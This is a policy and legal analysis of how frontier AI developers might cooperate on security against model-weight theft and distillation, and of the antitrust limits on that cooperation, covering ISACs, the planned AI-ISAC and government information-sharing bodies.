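# Collective security arrangements among frontier AI developers and their antitrust limits

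## Weakest-link risk and the competition rules on agreements between rivals

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, compete for customers, researchers and computing power. They also face the same attackers, including foreign intelligence services, criminal groups and companies that want a leading model without paying to develop one. In a collective security arrangement, several developers agree to help protect each other's systems, for instance by sharing warnings or inspecting each other's defenses. Because the members are rivals, antitrust law (the American name for competition law) limits what they may agree on. The European Union has its own competition rules, but the main members of such arrangements are American companies, and the central statute for them is the Sherman Act of 1890.

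### Why one developer's security matters to another

The most valuable thing a thief can take from a developer is its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever copies them can run the model without training it, and the developer cannot recall the copy. RAND, a research organization, described the weights in 2024 as a developer's "crown jewels" because they are the product of all its spending on data, algorithms and computing power. By then, RAND knew of at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly.

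Leading developers have models of broadly similar ability, so a thief seeking frontier capabilities has little reason to prefer one developer's model over another's. The same is true of adversarial distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of another company's model, gathered at scale against that company's terms, to copy its abilities. According to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, whose writers helped develop a legislative proposal on the subject, if several American companies have comparable models, access to any one of them could be enough for a Chinese developer to build its own. A developer that spends heavily on defense therefore gets less for its money while another company's comparable model is less well protected.

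Attackers have another advantage, which Brundage describes in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*. They need to succeed only once, and they have many possible ways in. Each additional developer gives them more. Because attackers can choose whom to attack, the risk to everyone in a group depends mainly on its least protected member, a problem called weakest-link risk.

Suppose, for illustration, that five developers have similar models, so that the theft of any one would do about the same damage. Four of them each have a 5% chance of having their weights stolen in a given year, and the fifth has a 30% chance. If the outcome at one developer does not affect the odds at another, the chance that all five get through the year without a theft is 0.95⁴ × 0.70, or about 57%. That leaves a 43% chance that at least one model is stolen. These figures can be used to compare remedies.

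| Change | Calculation | Chance of at least one theft in a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 − 0.95⁴ × 0.70 | 43% |
| The four strong developers halve their risk to 2.5% | 1 − 0.975⁴ × 0.70 | 37% |
| The four strong developers reduce their risk to zero | 1 − 1⁴ × 0.70 | 30% |
| The weak developer reduces its risk to 5% | 1 − 0.95⁵ | 23% |

Bringing the weak developer up to the ordinary standard reduces the overall risk more than perfect security at the other four would. Cutting the weak developer's risk from 30% to about 22% would achieve as much as halving the risk at all four strong ones. It would probably also cost less, since the weak developer can copy measures that the others already use.

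The result depends on both assumptions. If the weak developer's model is a year behind the others, its theft does less harm, and the case for helping it is weaker. It is also doubtful that the thefts would be independent. If an attacker surveys all five developers and targets only the one with the weakest security, the strong developers' improvements do nothing to reduce the risk until the weak one catches up. A flaw in software that all five use would make thefts tend to happen together, which lowers the chance of at least one theft below 43%, though never below the weak developer's own 30%.

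In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee expects developers to tighten security after a theft, which would make later thefts harder. That does not lower the 43%, because the first theft has already happened by then. To lower it, the weak developer has to tighten its security after a failed attempt on another developer, which it can do only if somebody tells it about the attempt.

### Four forms of arrangement

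The oldest and loosest form is the information sharing and analysis center (ISAC), a member body that collects and distributes threat information within an industry. Much of this information consists of threat indicators, which are pieces of data that help to recognize an attack, such as a network address, an account pattern or a file fingerprint. An ISAC gives a weak developer cheap access to warnings it could not have produced itself, but the warnings don't help a company that has nobody on duty to act on them.

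In direct threat-intelligence exchange, security teams at two or more developers tell each other what they have seen without going through a central body. This is often faster and more detailed than a general bulletin. A team might describe how an intruder moved through a network or which employee the intruder tried to bribe. But such exchange depends on trust and reciprocity. A weak developer has less to offer in return, and others may doubt that it can keep their information secret.

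In a mutual audit, developers inspect one another's defenses, or send outsiders to do so, and report the flaws they find. This directly helps the weak developer, which learns of a flaw before an attacker finds it. Mutual audits also expose a company more than other forms of cooperation do, because a rival's inspector may learn about its research and plans.

Shared operations go further, with members jointly running part of their defense, such as a center that monitors all their networks or a team that tests them with simulated attacks. This could give a small company much better protection than it could afford alone. But attackers could also target the shared system, and a break-in there could expose several developers at once. The assumption that failures are independent leaves out this kind of linked failure.

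None of the four helps a developer that stays outside. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for security cooperation, include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Just Security pointed out in 2026 that SpaceXAI does not belong to it, and neither do any startups or smaller companies. The weakest-link concern is about small firms with small security budgets, though being outside the Forum does not itself make a company's security weak.

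### The Sherman Act and its two tests

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Courts have long read this to forbid only unreasonable restraints, because every contract binds somebody and a literal reading would cover nearly all of them. Section 1 also requires an agreement, so a developer that decides by itself to harden its systems, drop a customer or hold back a model does not violate it, even if its rivals later do the same for their own reasons.

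Courts apply the per se rule to some agreements, condemning them without examining their effects. The rule covers price-fixing, bid-rigging, the division of markets or customers, and what the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies, calls "certain types of boycotts". Once the plaintiff proves that such an agreement exists, the defendant loses, whatever its reasons for making it.

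Everything else comes under the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. In *NCAA v. Alston*, a case about limits on what colleges could offer their athletes, the U.S. Supreme Court (2021) described three steps:

1. The plaintiff must prove that the agreement has a substantial anticompetitive effect.
2. If so, the defendant must show a procompetitive rationale, meaning some way in which the agreement makes the market work better.
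3. If the defendant manages that, the plaintiff can still win by showing that less anticompetitive means could reasonably achieve the same benefit.

Most plaintiffs fail at the first step. The Court cited a count by a group of professors in which 809 of 897 rule-of-reason cases since 1977, or 90%, ended because the plaintiff had not shown a substantial anticompetitive effect. This helps most security arrangements. A plaintiff challenging an exchange of malicious network addresses, for example, would have to show that it raised prices or made AI models worse, and it is hard to see how it would do either. The Court also observed that a group with a very small market share can usually do no harm to competition, but an agreement among all the leading developers could not rely on that observation.

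Exchanging information can cause rivals legal trouble in two ways. Often the exchange serves as evidence. If rivals swap price lists and their prices then rise together, a court may infer a secret agreement on prices. But the exchange can also be the violation itself. In the classic case, *United States v. Container Corp.* (1969), makers of cardboard boxes told each other what they charged particular customers without ever agreeing to stick to a price. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the government because a few sellers dominated the market, the boxes were interchangeable, and a seller who knew a competitor's price usually matched it.

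Federal agencies have rarely sued on this second theory, as the law firm WilmerHale noted in *DOJ, States Reach Significant Settlement in Agri Stats Information Sharing Antitrust Litigation* (2026), but they are using it now. Agri Stats collected prices, output and costs from competing meat processors and sent the standardized data back to them. A settlement the Justice Department proposed in May 2026 would require the company to stop exchanging competitively sensitive information. Such information includes prices, costs, capacity or release plans that let rivals predict and match each other's conduct. Two months earlier, the department had filed a statement in a private suit against turkey producers over the same service. It took no position on the merits, according to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026), but the complaint in that suit also includes a rule-of-reason claim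 based on information exchange.

Company lawyers are careful because the penalties are severe. A corporation can be fined up to $100 million, sometimes more, for a criminal violation, and an individual can be fined up to $1 million and imprisoned for up to ten years. The FTC notes, however, that prosecutors typically reserve criminal charges for intentional and clear violations such as price-fixing. Members of a security arrangement are more likely to face a civil suit. The Clayton Act of 1914 allows private parties harmed by a violation to sue for triple damages, so an unlawful agreement that cost customers $200 million could cost its members $600 million. Most states also have their own antitrust laws.

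Developers can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether it intends to challenge conduct that a firm proposes. These letters often take months, though, and neither a letter nor a general policy statement stops a customer or a state attorney general from suing. In late 2024 the FTC and the Justice Department also withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors, and in 2026 they were still asking the public what new ones should cover. Just Security reports that employees of some leading developers often name their own lawyers' antitrust worries as a central reason why the companies do not cooperate more. Those accounts come from off-the-record meetings, and a company that dislikes its rivals could be using the lawyers as an excuse, but the legal risk does give developers a reason to be cautious.

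### Safety as a defense: the *Professional Engineers* case

The obvious defense to an antitrust suit over a security arrangement would be that the arrangement made everyone safer. The leading decision on that defense is the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society had 69,000 members, including some 12,000 consulting engineers who designed bridges, factories and other structures for clients. Its code of ethics forbade competitive bidding. Engineers could not discuss fees until the client had chosen one of them, and they had to withdraw if the client insisted on comparing prices first.

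When the government sued, the society argued that competitive bidding would push engineers to offer the lowest possible price, which would lower the quality of their work and put people in danger. The trial court ruled against the society without deciding whether this was true. The appeal concerned that omission, and the Supreme Court held that the trial court was right to leave the question undecided.

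The U.S. Supreme Court reasoned that the rule of reason allows only arguments about the effect on competition. Congress had already decided that competition is good policy, so a defendant who claims that competition itself endangers the public is asking the court to overrule Congress. The Court called the society's defense "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It added that cars, drugs, food and aircraft parts can all kill people if badly made, so an exception for dangerous products would amount to repealing the statute. Industries that want an exemption must ask Congress for one, as farm cooperatives and insurers had done. Two of the justices who agreed with the result declined to join this part of the opinion because they thought it went too far for the moment, but the Court endorsed it again in *Alston* 43 years later.

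A court will therefore not weigh the security benefits of an agreement between frontier developers against its harm to competition. If an agreement raised prices but cut the yearly chance of a theft from 43% to 23%, the lower risk would be no defense to the higher prices. The weakest-link argument is especially hard to make because it conflicts with the Court's view that buyers who are free to choose will reward safety along with price and quality. It holds that a developer's customers will not pay enough for security because much of the harm from a theft falls on other people. Economists would call that argument sound, but to a court applying *Professional Engineers* it looks like the engineers' claim that competition does not work in their industry.

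However, the decision applies only where an agreement suppresses competition, and many security arrangements do not. The U.S. Supreme Court noted that lower courts had upheld safety-related limits on marketing a product, provided that the limits had no anticompetitive effect and were reasonably ancillary to protecting the public or shielding the seller from liability. Developers can also defend security agreements on grounds that courts accept under the rule of reason, because joint defense lowers costs and business customers want a supplier that is hard to steal from.

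Antitrust specialists disagree about how much room this leaves. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of them how the law should treat competing AI firms that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities for safety reasons. Several thought existing principles could handle such agreements. One objected that this would invite agencies and courts to offset harm to competition with other kinds of benefit, which *Professional Engineers* arguably forbids, and that they would then have to consider any number of other social goals. Under current law, the objector has the stronger argument. The Chamber does not name the contributors it quotes or say how many replied, so the answers are better evidence of the range of opinion than of how common each view is.

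### Typical agreements from low to high legal risk

Developers might exchange attack indicators, exchange security practices, adopt joint standards, jointly ban customers, or jointly delay releases, listed here from lowest to highest antitrust risk. This ranking is based on general competition rules, not rulings on AI companies, and the details of an agreement can raise or lower its risk.

Attack indicators, such as malicious network addresses, are the safest thing to share because they reveal nothing about a rival's prices or plans. The agencies have said that exchanges of technical cyber threat information are unlikely to raise concerns, according to the law firm Pillsbury, and a 2015 statute adds protection for much of this sharing. Developers have an innocent reason for sharing indicators with each other without publishing them, since publication would tell attackers what the defenders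 know. The practice might still look bad at first, because Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, told the press in the Agri Stats case that it is a "significant red flag" when companies share information with their closest competitors but keep it from the wider market, as the Western Livestock Journal reported. Account data needs more care than indicators because it can show one developer who another's customers are.

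The next category is exchanges about security practices, such as how a developer limits access to its weights or screens its staff. These exchanges concern defense, but they can also reveal commercial information. A plan of the machines that hold the weights may reveal a rival's computing capacity, and the date of a security review may reveal when a product will be released. Frontier AI also has few sellers, like the cardboard box industry of the 1960s, although its products are much less alike. Companies can lower the risk by using a clean team, a walled-off group, often of outsiders, that handles rivals' sensitive data and passes on only what is safe to share. Mutual audits are among the riskiest exchanges in this category because an inspector sees more than a company would put in writing.

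A joint standard, such as a minimum level of protection for model weights, commits each member to a course of conduct. The FTC regards dealings in standard-setting bodies as often good for competition, and a standard that doesn't restrict prices or release dates should usually be lawful. The main legal risk is exclusion. An association with a large share of the market may break the law if it withholds benefits that outside rivals need in order to compete. The FTC gives the example of estate agents' boards that shut certain brokers out of the shared listings of homes for sale. A security body that turned away a weak developer could face the same complaint. Antitrust law and the weakest-link argument both favor admitting that developer, since exclusion would also leave it more vulnerable to theft. The two conflict if the standard is so expensive that small developers cannot meet it. One of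 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's contributors warned of a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

Joint bans on customers carry considerably more risk. Any company may refuse a customer on its own. If one developer warns the others that an account is harvesting outputs for distillation, and each checks its own records and makes its own decision, they have done little more than share an indicator. If they agree that a ban by one means a ban by all, they have formed a group boycott, an agreement among competitors to refuse to deal with a particular firm or customer. The FTC says that this may be illegal, especially if the group has market power. Protection against theft is a decent business justification if the court is willing to consider one. But a customer who distills models is usually building a competing model, and enforcers object most to boycotts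 intended to disadvantage a competitor. A startup that the group banned by mistake would also make a sympathetic plaintiff.

Joint release delays carry the most antitrust risk. They are a form of output restriction, an agreement among competitors to make, release or improve less than they otherwise would. *Illegal Business Practices*, a 2004 FTC guide, treats such agreements as illegal because a smaller supply drives up the price, and in *Alston* the U.S. Supreme Court repeated that courts ordinarily condemn them per se. Even Just Security, which favors coordinated limits on early access to slow distillation, concedes that they could be a per se violation.

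Developers could argue against the per se rule, because courts are supposed to keep it for kinds of restraint they know well from experience, and they have little experience of companies that hold back software until they have secured it. That argument might persuade a court to apply the rule of reason, but developers would then have to explain how customers gained from waiting, without relying on public safety. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, a lawyer's analysis from September 2026, is more hopeful about joint safety work in general and sees several existing routes with different degrees of protection. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reported in the same month that a top American official wanted to hear more about possible AI safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem.

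## Information sharing and analysis centers, from banking to the planned center for AI

American banks have exchanged attack indicators through a common center since 1999. The idea came from Presidential Decision Directive 63 (PDD-63), which President Clinton signed in May 1998 to protect critical infrastructure, the systems such as power, water and banking that the rest of the economy depends on. Private companies own most of these systems, so the government could not defend them on its own or see most of the attacks on them. Clinton told officials to encourage the owners to set up a center that would gather reports, remove identifying details and pass the results to industry and government. He left the design to the companies, and each industry built its own center instead of the single one the directive described.

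The Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center (FS-ISAC) was the first to open, in October 1999, as a private body funded by its members. It grew slowly at first, with 68 members in 2004, mostly large firms, but had more than 4,000 ten years later. In the meantime, the Treasury had paid for a better system. Dues rise with a firm's assets, so small banks pay little. In November 2014, the federal bank regulators recommended that institutions of every size join. Frontier AI developers have no comparable supervisor to urge smaller ones to join a center.

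### How a warning travels from one bank to the others

Suppose a clerk at a regional bank opens a false invoice, and the bank's security team finds that the attached program is sending data to a server abroad. The server's address and the file's fingerprint are threat indicators. The team enters them on the center's members-only site with a description of the email. The team can name the bank or submit the report anonymously. It also attaches a label that specifies how widely recipients may share the report.

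Many centers take their labels from the Traffic Light Protocol, whose current version has five. Visner (2026), testifying for the space industry's ISAC before a House subcommittee, said the ISAC's watch center in Colorado Springs uses the protocol for reports that combine data from members, partners and open sources.

| Label | Who may see the information |
|---|---|
| Red | Only the individuals who receive it |
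| Amber+Strict | People in the recipient's organization who need it |
| Amber | The same people, and those of the organization's clients who need it |
| Green | The recipient's wider community, but not the public |
| Clear | Anyone |

The labels have no legal force of their own, so a center has to enforce them through its membership terms.

The center's analysts then check the report. If the address belongs to a large cloud company, blocking it could cut members off from hundreds of harmless sites. The analysts also look for matching reports, since a server that three banks have seen probably belongs to a campaign against the whole industry. Much like a clean team in antitrust practice, they remove anything that would identify the victim. They then add advice and send an alert.

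At a large bank, software can load the new indicators automatically and block the server within minutes. Staff can then search old records for earlier connections to it. If they find one, they have discovered a break-in they had missed and can report what the intruder did next. A bank with one part-time security employee may not read the alert until the following week.

Limiting what members can share outside a center protects the victim, but it can also keep a warning from people who need it. In February 2000, attacks knocked Yahoo, eBay and other large websites offline. The Associated Press reported that bank security staff had received warnings through their new center days earlier, and that the center's rules barred them from sharing the warnings with federal investigators. An AI center open only to the largest developers could likewise leave smaller ones without warnings they need.

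### Two economic models of sharing between rivals

The bank that reported the false invoice helped its competitors after it had suffered the attack itself. Reporting took staff time and carried some risk that the bank's name would leak. Two well-known economic models differ on when a company would share such information.

Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, treat a rival's information as a partial replacement for a company's own security spending. In a simplified version of their model, company *i* chooses its spending *xᵢ* to make this total as small as possible:

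*xᵢ* + *L* × *P*(*xᵢ* + *θxⱼ*)

Here *L* is the loss from a breach, and *P* is the chance of one, which falls as protection rises. The rival spends *xⱼ*, and *θ* is the fraction of that spending that reaches company *i* as useful information. Company *i* adds protection until another dollar spent would save less than a dollar in expected losses. It stops at the same level of protection whether that protection comes from its own budget or its rival's, so it cuts its budget when it receives information.

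Suppose two identical companies each want protection worth $10 million a year, and *θ* is one quarter when the other side shares.

| | Company A spends | Company B spends |
|---|---|---|
| Neither shares | $10 million | $10 million |
| Both share | $8 million | $8 million |
| B shares, A only receives | $7.5 million | $10 million |

Both save money if both share, but A saves more by free-riding, which means receiving information and giving none. B then spends more because it must find everything out for itself, and A benefits from a quarter of that extra spending. If B reasons the same way, nobody shares and both are back at $10 million. Gordon and colleagues concluded that a center's members need some further incentive to contribute.

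In this simple version, sharing saves money without making either company safer, since each ends up with the same $10 million of protection. In the full model, security can rise or fall, depending on how the two kinds of protection interact. A company that can afford only $2 million of the protection it wants will not cut its budget when warnings arrive. Its large partner would spend $9.5 million, and a quarter of that would reach the small company as information worth about $2.4 million, more than doubling its protection. This extension of the model is the best theoretical case for a sharing center as a remedy for weakest-link risk, but it depends on the small company being able to use what it receives.

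Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, reached more hopeful results from different assumptions. They modeled two companies that sell competing products. Each decides how much information to share and how much to invest in security technology, and then they set prices. Sharing is risky because information can leak, but customers buy more from a safer company. Under these conditions, sharing and investment reinforce each other. Sharing is also worth more when the two products are close substitutes, which suggests that fierce competitors have the most to gain from a center.

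This result looks encouraging because frontier models are fairly close substitutes, but it relies on customers rewarding security, which they may not do enough when a theft mostly harms other people. The economic model also implies that larger companies gain more from sharing, which is discouraging for the weakest-link argument.

Neither model includes an attacker who fails at one company and tries the next. An ordinary business might be content to see a thief move on to a competitor, but a frontier developer has more reason to object, because whoever steals a comparable AI model from the competitor may start competing with both companies.

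### Who contributes, and who can use what arrives

There is little public evidence on who contributes because centers keep their traffic confidential. *To Share or Not to Share* (Mermoud et al., 2019) surveyed 262 members of Switzerland's national center and found that sharing was linked to personal attitudes, including whether people expected something in return. Denise Anderson, who runs the health industry's center, said in Health-ISAC's *ISACs confront AI's promise and peril for threat intelligence-sharing* that members have to see value in the information. These sources cannot show how many members only read, but they suggest that contributions depend on more than a company's formal commitment to share.

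Fear of free-riding is clearest among companies that sell security. Banks hire specialists to get fraudulent copies of their websites removed, and each specialist keeps a list of the sites it has found. *The Phish-Market Protocol* (Moran and Moore, 2010) describes how these specialists refused to exchange lists because they feared that a competitor with a shorter list would stop searching and use theirs to win over their clients. Some fraudulent sites therefore stayed online because the company hired to remove them did not know about them, although a competitor did.

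Banks share threat intelligence more easily than specialist security firms do because few customers choose a bank for it. Frontier AI developers are somewhere between the two. They mainly sell general-purpose models, but knowledge of attacks is partly their product, because they also sell those models as tools for finding software flaws and promise business customers that their data will be safe.

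Pooling information can reveal a lot because each defender sees only a small part of what attackers do. *A Different Cup of TI?* (Bouwman et al., 2020) compared the threat indicators that two leading vendors sold on 22 attacker groups that both tracked. On average, only 2.5% to 4.0% of the indicators overlapped, so a company that bought one service would have missed nearly everything in the other.

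It is less certain how much companies gain from the reports they receive. In *The Abuse Sharing Economy*, Thomas and colleagues (2016) studied 45 million network addresses that had attacked six Google services, to measure how much reports from some services would have helped the others. The average service could have stopped 14% of its abusive traffic this way, but blocking every reported address would also have shut out far too many innocent users. Someone has to judge which warnings to act on, and small companies often have nobody to do it. The security professionals whom Bouwman and colleagues interviewed cared more about saving their analysts' time than about complete coverage.

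This supports Gal-Or and Ghose's view that information is worth more to a company that has already invested in using it. A small member still gains something, especially if the center sends it a short list of urgent steps. None of these studies measured whether small companies suffer fewer breaches after joining a center, which is the evidence most needed to assess the weakest-link argument. The largest banks wanted closer cooperation than a center with thousands of members could offer, and in 2016 eight of them set up their own joint analysis center.

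### The planned AI-ISAC

The White House proposed an ISAC for AI in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would set it up with two partners, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the Office of the National Cyber Director. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it would be the first ISAC for a technology instead of an industry. AI companies would probably use it to exchange information about threats and to brief the government, which could then warn other businesses about new kinds of phishing, self-directing malware or flaws in AI models. (A private body that launched at the Kennedy Space Center in December 2023, and that EIN Presswire's *New Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing Analysis Center (AI-ISAC) Launches* (2023) announced under the same name, is a different organization.)

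The plan describes the center's purpose as sharing AI-security threat information "across U.S. critical infrastructure sectors". Banks, hospitals and power companies would be among its main beneficiaries. This purpose overlaps with helping frontier developers protect one another, but a center could serve it well and still do little for the developers. For example, it might send hospitals excellent warnings about AI-written phishing while a developer whose staff were taking bribes from a thief did not warn its rivals.

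Progress has been slow. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* reported that Nick Andersen, then the head of cybersecurity at DHS's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), told reporters in February 2026 that the proposal was "a pre-decisional memo right now". He knew of no timeline. Officials were still weighing several options, including how to divide leadership between government and industry, and did not want to duplicate what companies already had. Andersen also hoped to design the center well enough that companies would feel no need for a separate group, although the Frontier Model Forum already gave its members their own channel for sharing information.

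By early December 2026, more than 16 months after the plan appeared, the government had not publicly announced that the AI-ISAC had opened or when it would. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) found that, as of August 27, seven of the plan's 103 recommendations had a completed public output, 54 were partially implemented and nine were in progress. It could not verify the other 33 from public information. Its discussion of security does not mention the AI-ISAC, but it reports that the White House had not publicly set up another exchange the plan called for, in which competing makers of synthetic DNA would warn each other about suspicious customers. Some work may be going on in private.

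The government did set up a separate AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury 30 days to form it in consultation with CISA, the National Security Agency and the National Cyber Director. Gold Eagle collects reports of software flaws found by AI systems, checks them, removes duplicates and helps get the most urgent flaws fixed. Participation is voluntary. Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reported that participants include developers of open-source models, although the White House did not name them.

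Gold Eagle does only part of an ISAC's job. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, explains that a report to the clearinghouse is separate from a report of an attack in progress, which must go through other channels. If intruders try and fail to steal one developer's weights, Gold Eagle will not warn other developers about them. It can reduce the risk that a flaw in shared software exposes several developers at once, if they install the fix. Experts consulted for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought the government had promised too much, but they expected some help in deciding what to fix first.

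It is also unclear who would run an AI-ISAC now. By the autumn of 2026, a White House AI task force was working on cybersecurity risks, and CISA had no visible part in it (Geller, *As the White House touts its AI task force*, 2026). On November 12, the task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks (EconoTimes, *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting*, 2026, based on a Reuters story). Evidently, the reporting that an AI-ISAC was supposed to organize had still not been worked out.

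### CIPAC, ANCHOR-CI and what the law protected

While officials worked on the AI center, companies lost an older forum for talking to the government. DHS created the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC) in 2006 as a framework for meetings where companies and officials discussed risks and plans. An ISAC, by contrast, passes warnings between companies day to day. Kristi Noem, then the secretary of homeland security, abolished CIPAC in March 2025. Its replacement, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience–Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI), followed on July 1, 2026.

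CIPAC did not protect companies from lawsuits, though press accounts often say that it gave them liability protection. Smart Cities Dive reported that ANCHOR-CI lacks this protection, and an official of WaterISAC, the water industry's center, made the same complaint in its *CISA Announces New ANCHOR-CI System for Public-Private Infrastructure Security Collaboration*.

CIPAC kept its discussions confidential through an exemption from the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972. The act applies when a federal agency sets up a group that includes outsiders to get its advice. Such a group must normally announce its meetings, open them to the public and make its records available. A bank could hardly describe an unrepaired weakness under those conditions. The Homeland Security Act of 2002 allows the secretary of homeland security to exempt a DHS advisory committee from these rules. *Washington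 Aims To Get Cyber Collaboration Back on Track* (2026), from the think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies, describes CIPAC's protection in these terms.

The exemption did not prevent customers from suing companies for negligence or price fixing. Competitors who agreed on prices at a CIPAC meeting would still have violated the Sherman Act. Other laws address some of the legal risks. A separate part of the 2002 act limits how certain security information that companies voluntarily give the government can be used in civil suits, and the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects much of the sharing of threat indicators.

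Much of the dispute about ANCHOR-CI therefore comes from loose wording. FDD states that the new body keeps CIPAC's legal protections. CyberScoop reported that key meetings will be exempt from the transparency laws, although it presented this as a difference from CIPAC. CIPAC never provided immunity from lawsuits, so ANCHOR-CI cannot have dropped it. Companies may still feel less safe. Even the narrower protection mattered to them, since the oil and gas industry stopped sharing its cyber working group's findings with the government until DHS restored that protection.

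The larger change is that CISA's director has the final say over ANCHOR-CI's members, though the agency responsible for an industry can recommend people. Each industry picked its own representatives under CIPAC. The new process could help a small AI developer that its larger rivals would have left out, but it could also let officials exclude a company they dislike. FDD urged CISA to publish its criteria and explain its choices. ANCHOR-CI has an initial term of two years, which the secretary may extend, according to ExecutiveGov.

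AI developers had no obvious seat in CIPAC, because its councils followed the 16 officially designated infrastructure sectors, and AI is not one of them. ANCHOR-CI adds cross-sector, regional and industry councils, and CISA could use one of them for AI. The nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation goes further and wants AI to become its own sector, including model weights and data centers, with CISA in charge. Designation often brings tailored threat intelligence and free help responding to attacks, which would matter most to a developer with a small security budget. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) reports that a former homeland security official expected a turf war over which agency should lead.

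### A new center or the existing channels

The information technology industry's own center, IT-ISAC, argued against a new body soon after the Action Plan appeared. Its paper *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* describes AI as one of many tools that attackers use, and observes that nobody has created an ISAC for phishing. Existing centers already discuss AI threats in terms of their own industries' needs, and they exchange reports through a national council. The government can already share any intelligence it has about AI threats with them. IT-ISAC has an institutional interest in this conclusion, but its point about duplication is fair, and CISA officials shared the concern.

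Another channel is the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), CISA's standing partnership with technology and security companies. In January 2025, CISA released a playbook for sharing information about attacks on AI systems through the JCDC (CISA, 2025). It covers attacks on AI developers and on companies that use AI. When a company reports an attack, CISA triages and analyzes the report and adds related facts before publishing or sharing the result, according to a fact sheet (CISA, 2025). The playbook's main weaknesses are that reporting is voluntary and that it depends on an agency that was trying to refill its depleted staff in early 2026.

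In September 2026, the Center for Internet Security (2026) announced a pilot with OpenAI and the existing ISAC for state and local governments, to test how AI could improve those governments' defenses. The pilot is useful to weakly protected organizations, but it does not protect any AI developer.

That difference is the main reason to doubt the IT-ISAC's argument. Its comparison with phishing works for attacks that use AI, but much less well for attacks on AI developers. Other frontier developers can share far more than a hospital's security team about how thieves might copy model weights or harvest outputs for adversarial distillation.

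Evidence from another specialized exchange supports giving AI developers their own forum, if its scope stays narrow. During the pandemic, more than 4,000 volunteers joined the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition to share information about attacks. *Helping Hands* (Bouwman et al., 2022) found that the coalition's list of malicious web domains came mostly from sources the industry already had. Existing detection systems already covered 58.4% of the listed domains, but only 25.1% of the few that concerned COVID-19. The volunteers added most when they kept to COVID-19, but their list drifted away from it.

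A narrow forum could be part of an existing organization. The IT-ISAC already runs special interest groups, and a closed group for AI developers inside it could probably start sooner than a center that still needs a host, a budget and a legal form. But companies sometimes want a body they control. In May 2026 eight large American communications companies, including AT&T, Verizon and T-Mobile, formed their own ISAC (BriefGlance, *Telecom Giants Unite, Form C2 ISAC to Fight AI-Powered Cyber Threats*, 2026), even though a government-run center for their industry had existed since 2000.

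FS-ISAC works partly because it has several thousand member banks, so a report from one of them can be anonymous. A center for frontier developers would have only six or seven members and couldn't offer the same anonymity. A description of the damaged system might be enough to identify the victim, and rivals could use the news to win its customers. Analysts could remove more detail, but that would make the warning less useful. One advantage of a small group is that members would soon notice who never contributes. Adding smaller developers would improve anonymity and bring in the companies most likely to need help, but the large developers would have to trust more people with their reports.

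The government's role is harder to settle. There is a strong reason to include officials, who hold classified intelligence about foreign thieves that no developer can gather. Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, proposes a joint government-industry center partly for this reason. She expects the need to spread from cyberattacks to biological threats, where no established way of sharing information exists. But she also describes how the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models on June 12, 2026, over a weakness that the company considered narrow, and let it restore them on June 30. Trust between the two sides was low afterward. A developer that found a serious flaw in its own defenses would have to consider whether reporting it to officials would bring help or another shutdown.

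## The 2014 antitrust statement and the 2015 law that protected cyber threat sharing

The 1998 directive that led banks to set up their center also made the Department of Energy responsible for coordinating security in the energy industries. Energy companies worried, as AI developers do now, that a court might treat an exchange of security information between competitors as a conspiracy. Over the next 17 years, the US government addressed this worry with a letter to one organization, then a policy statement, and finally a statute.

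### The 2000 letter to the Electric Power Research Institute

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a nonprofit that does technical research for the energy industries, asked the Justice Department for a business review letter about a proposed security program. Members would exchange good practice, such as how to test a control system for weaknesses or restore service after an attack. They would also report security flaws in particular products to each other and to the manufacturers, along with test results and possible fixes. EPRI thought it might later add warnings about attacks in progress.

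EPRI promised several safeguards:

- Members would exchange information only about physical and cyber security.
- Nobody would disclose a company's prices, capacity or future plans, or discuss what specific equipment cost.
- Suppliers would not use the program to discuss or negotiate among themselves over any member, and neither EPRI nor the members would recommend for or against a supplier's products.
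- Each member would decide for itself what to buy and how much risk to accept.
- Any company directly involved in producing, transmitting or distributing energy could join on equal terms.

On October 2, 2000, the Department of Justice (2000) replied that it was not inclined to challenge the program. It expected no harm to competition as long as members limited themselves to security and observed the bans on discussing prices, purchasing and future products. The program might even help competition, it said, if it made security cheaper and consumers got some of the savings. The department kept the right to sue if the program proved anticompetitive in practice.

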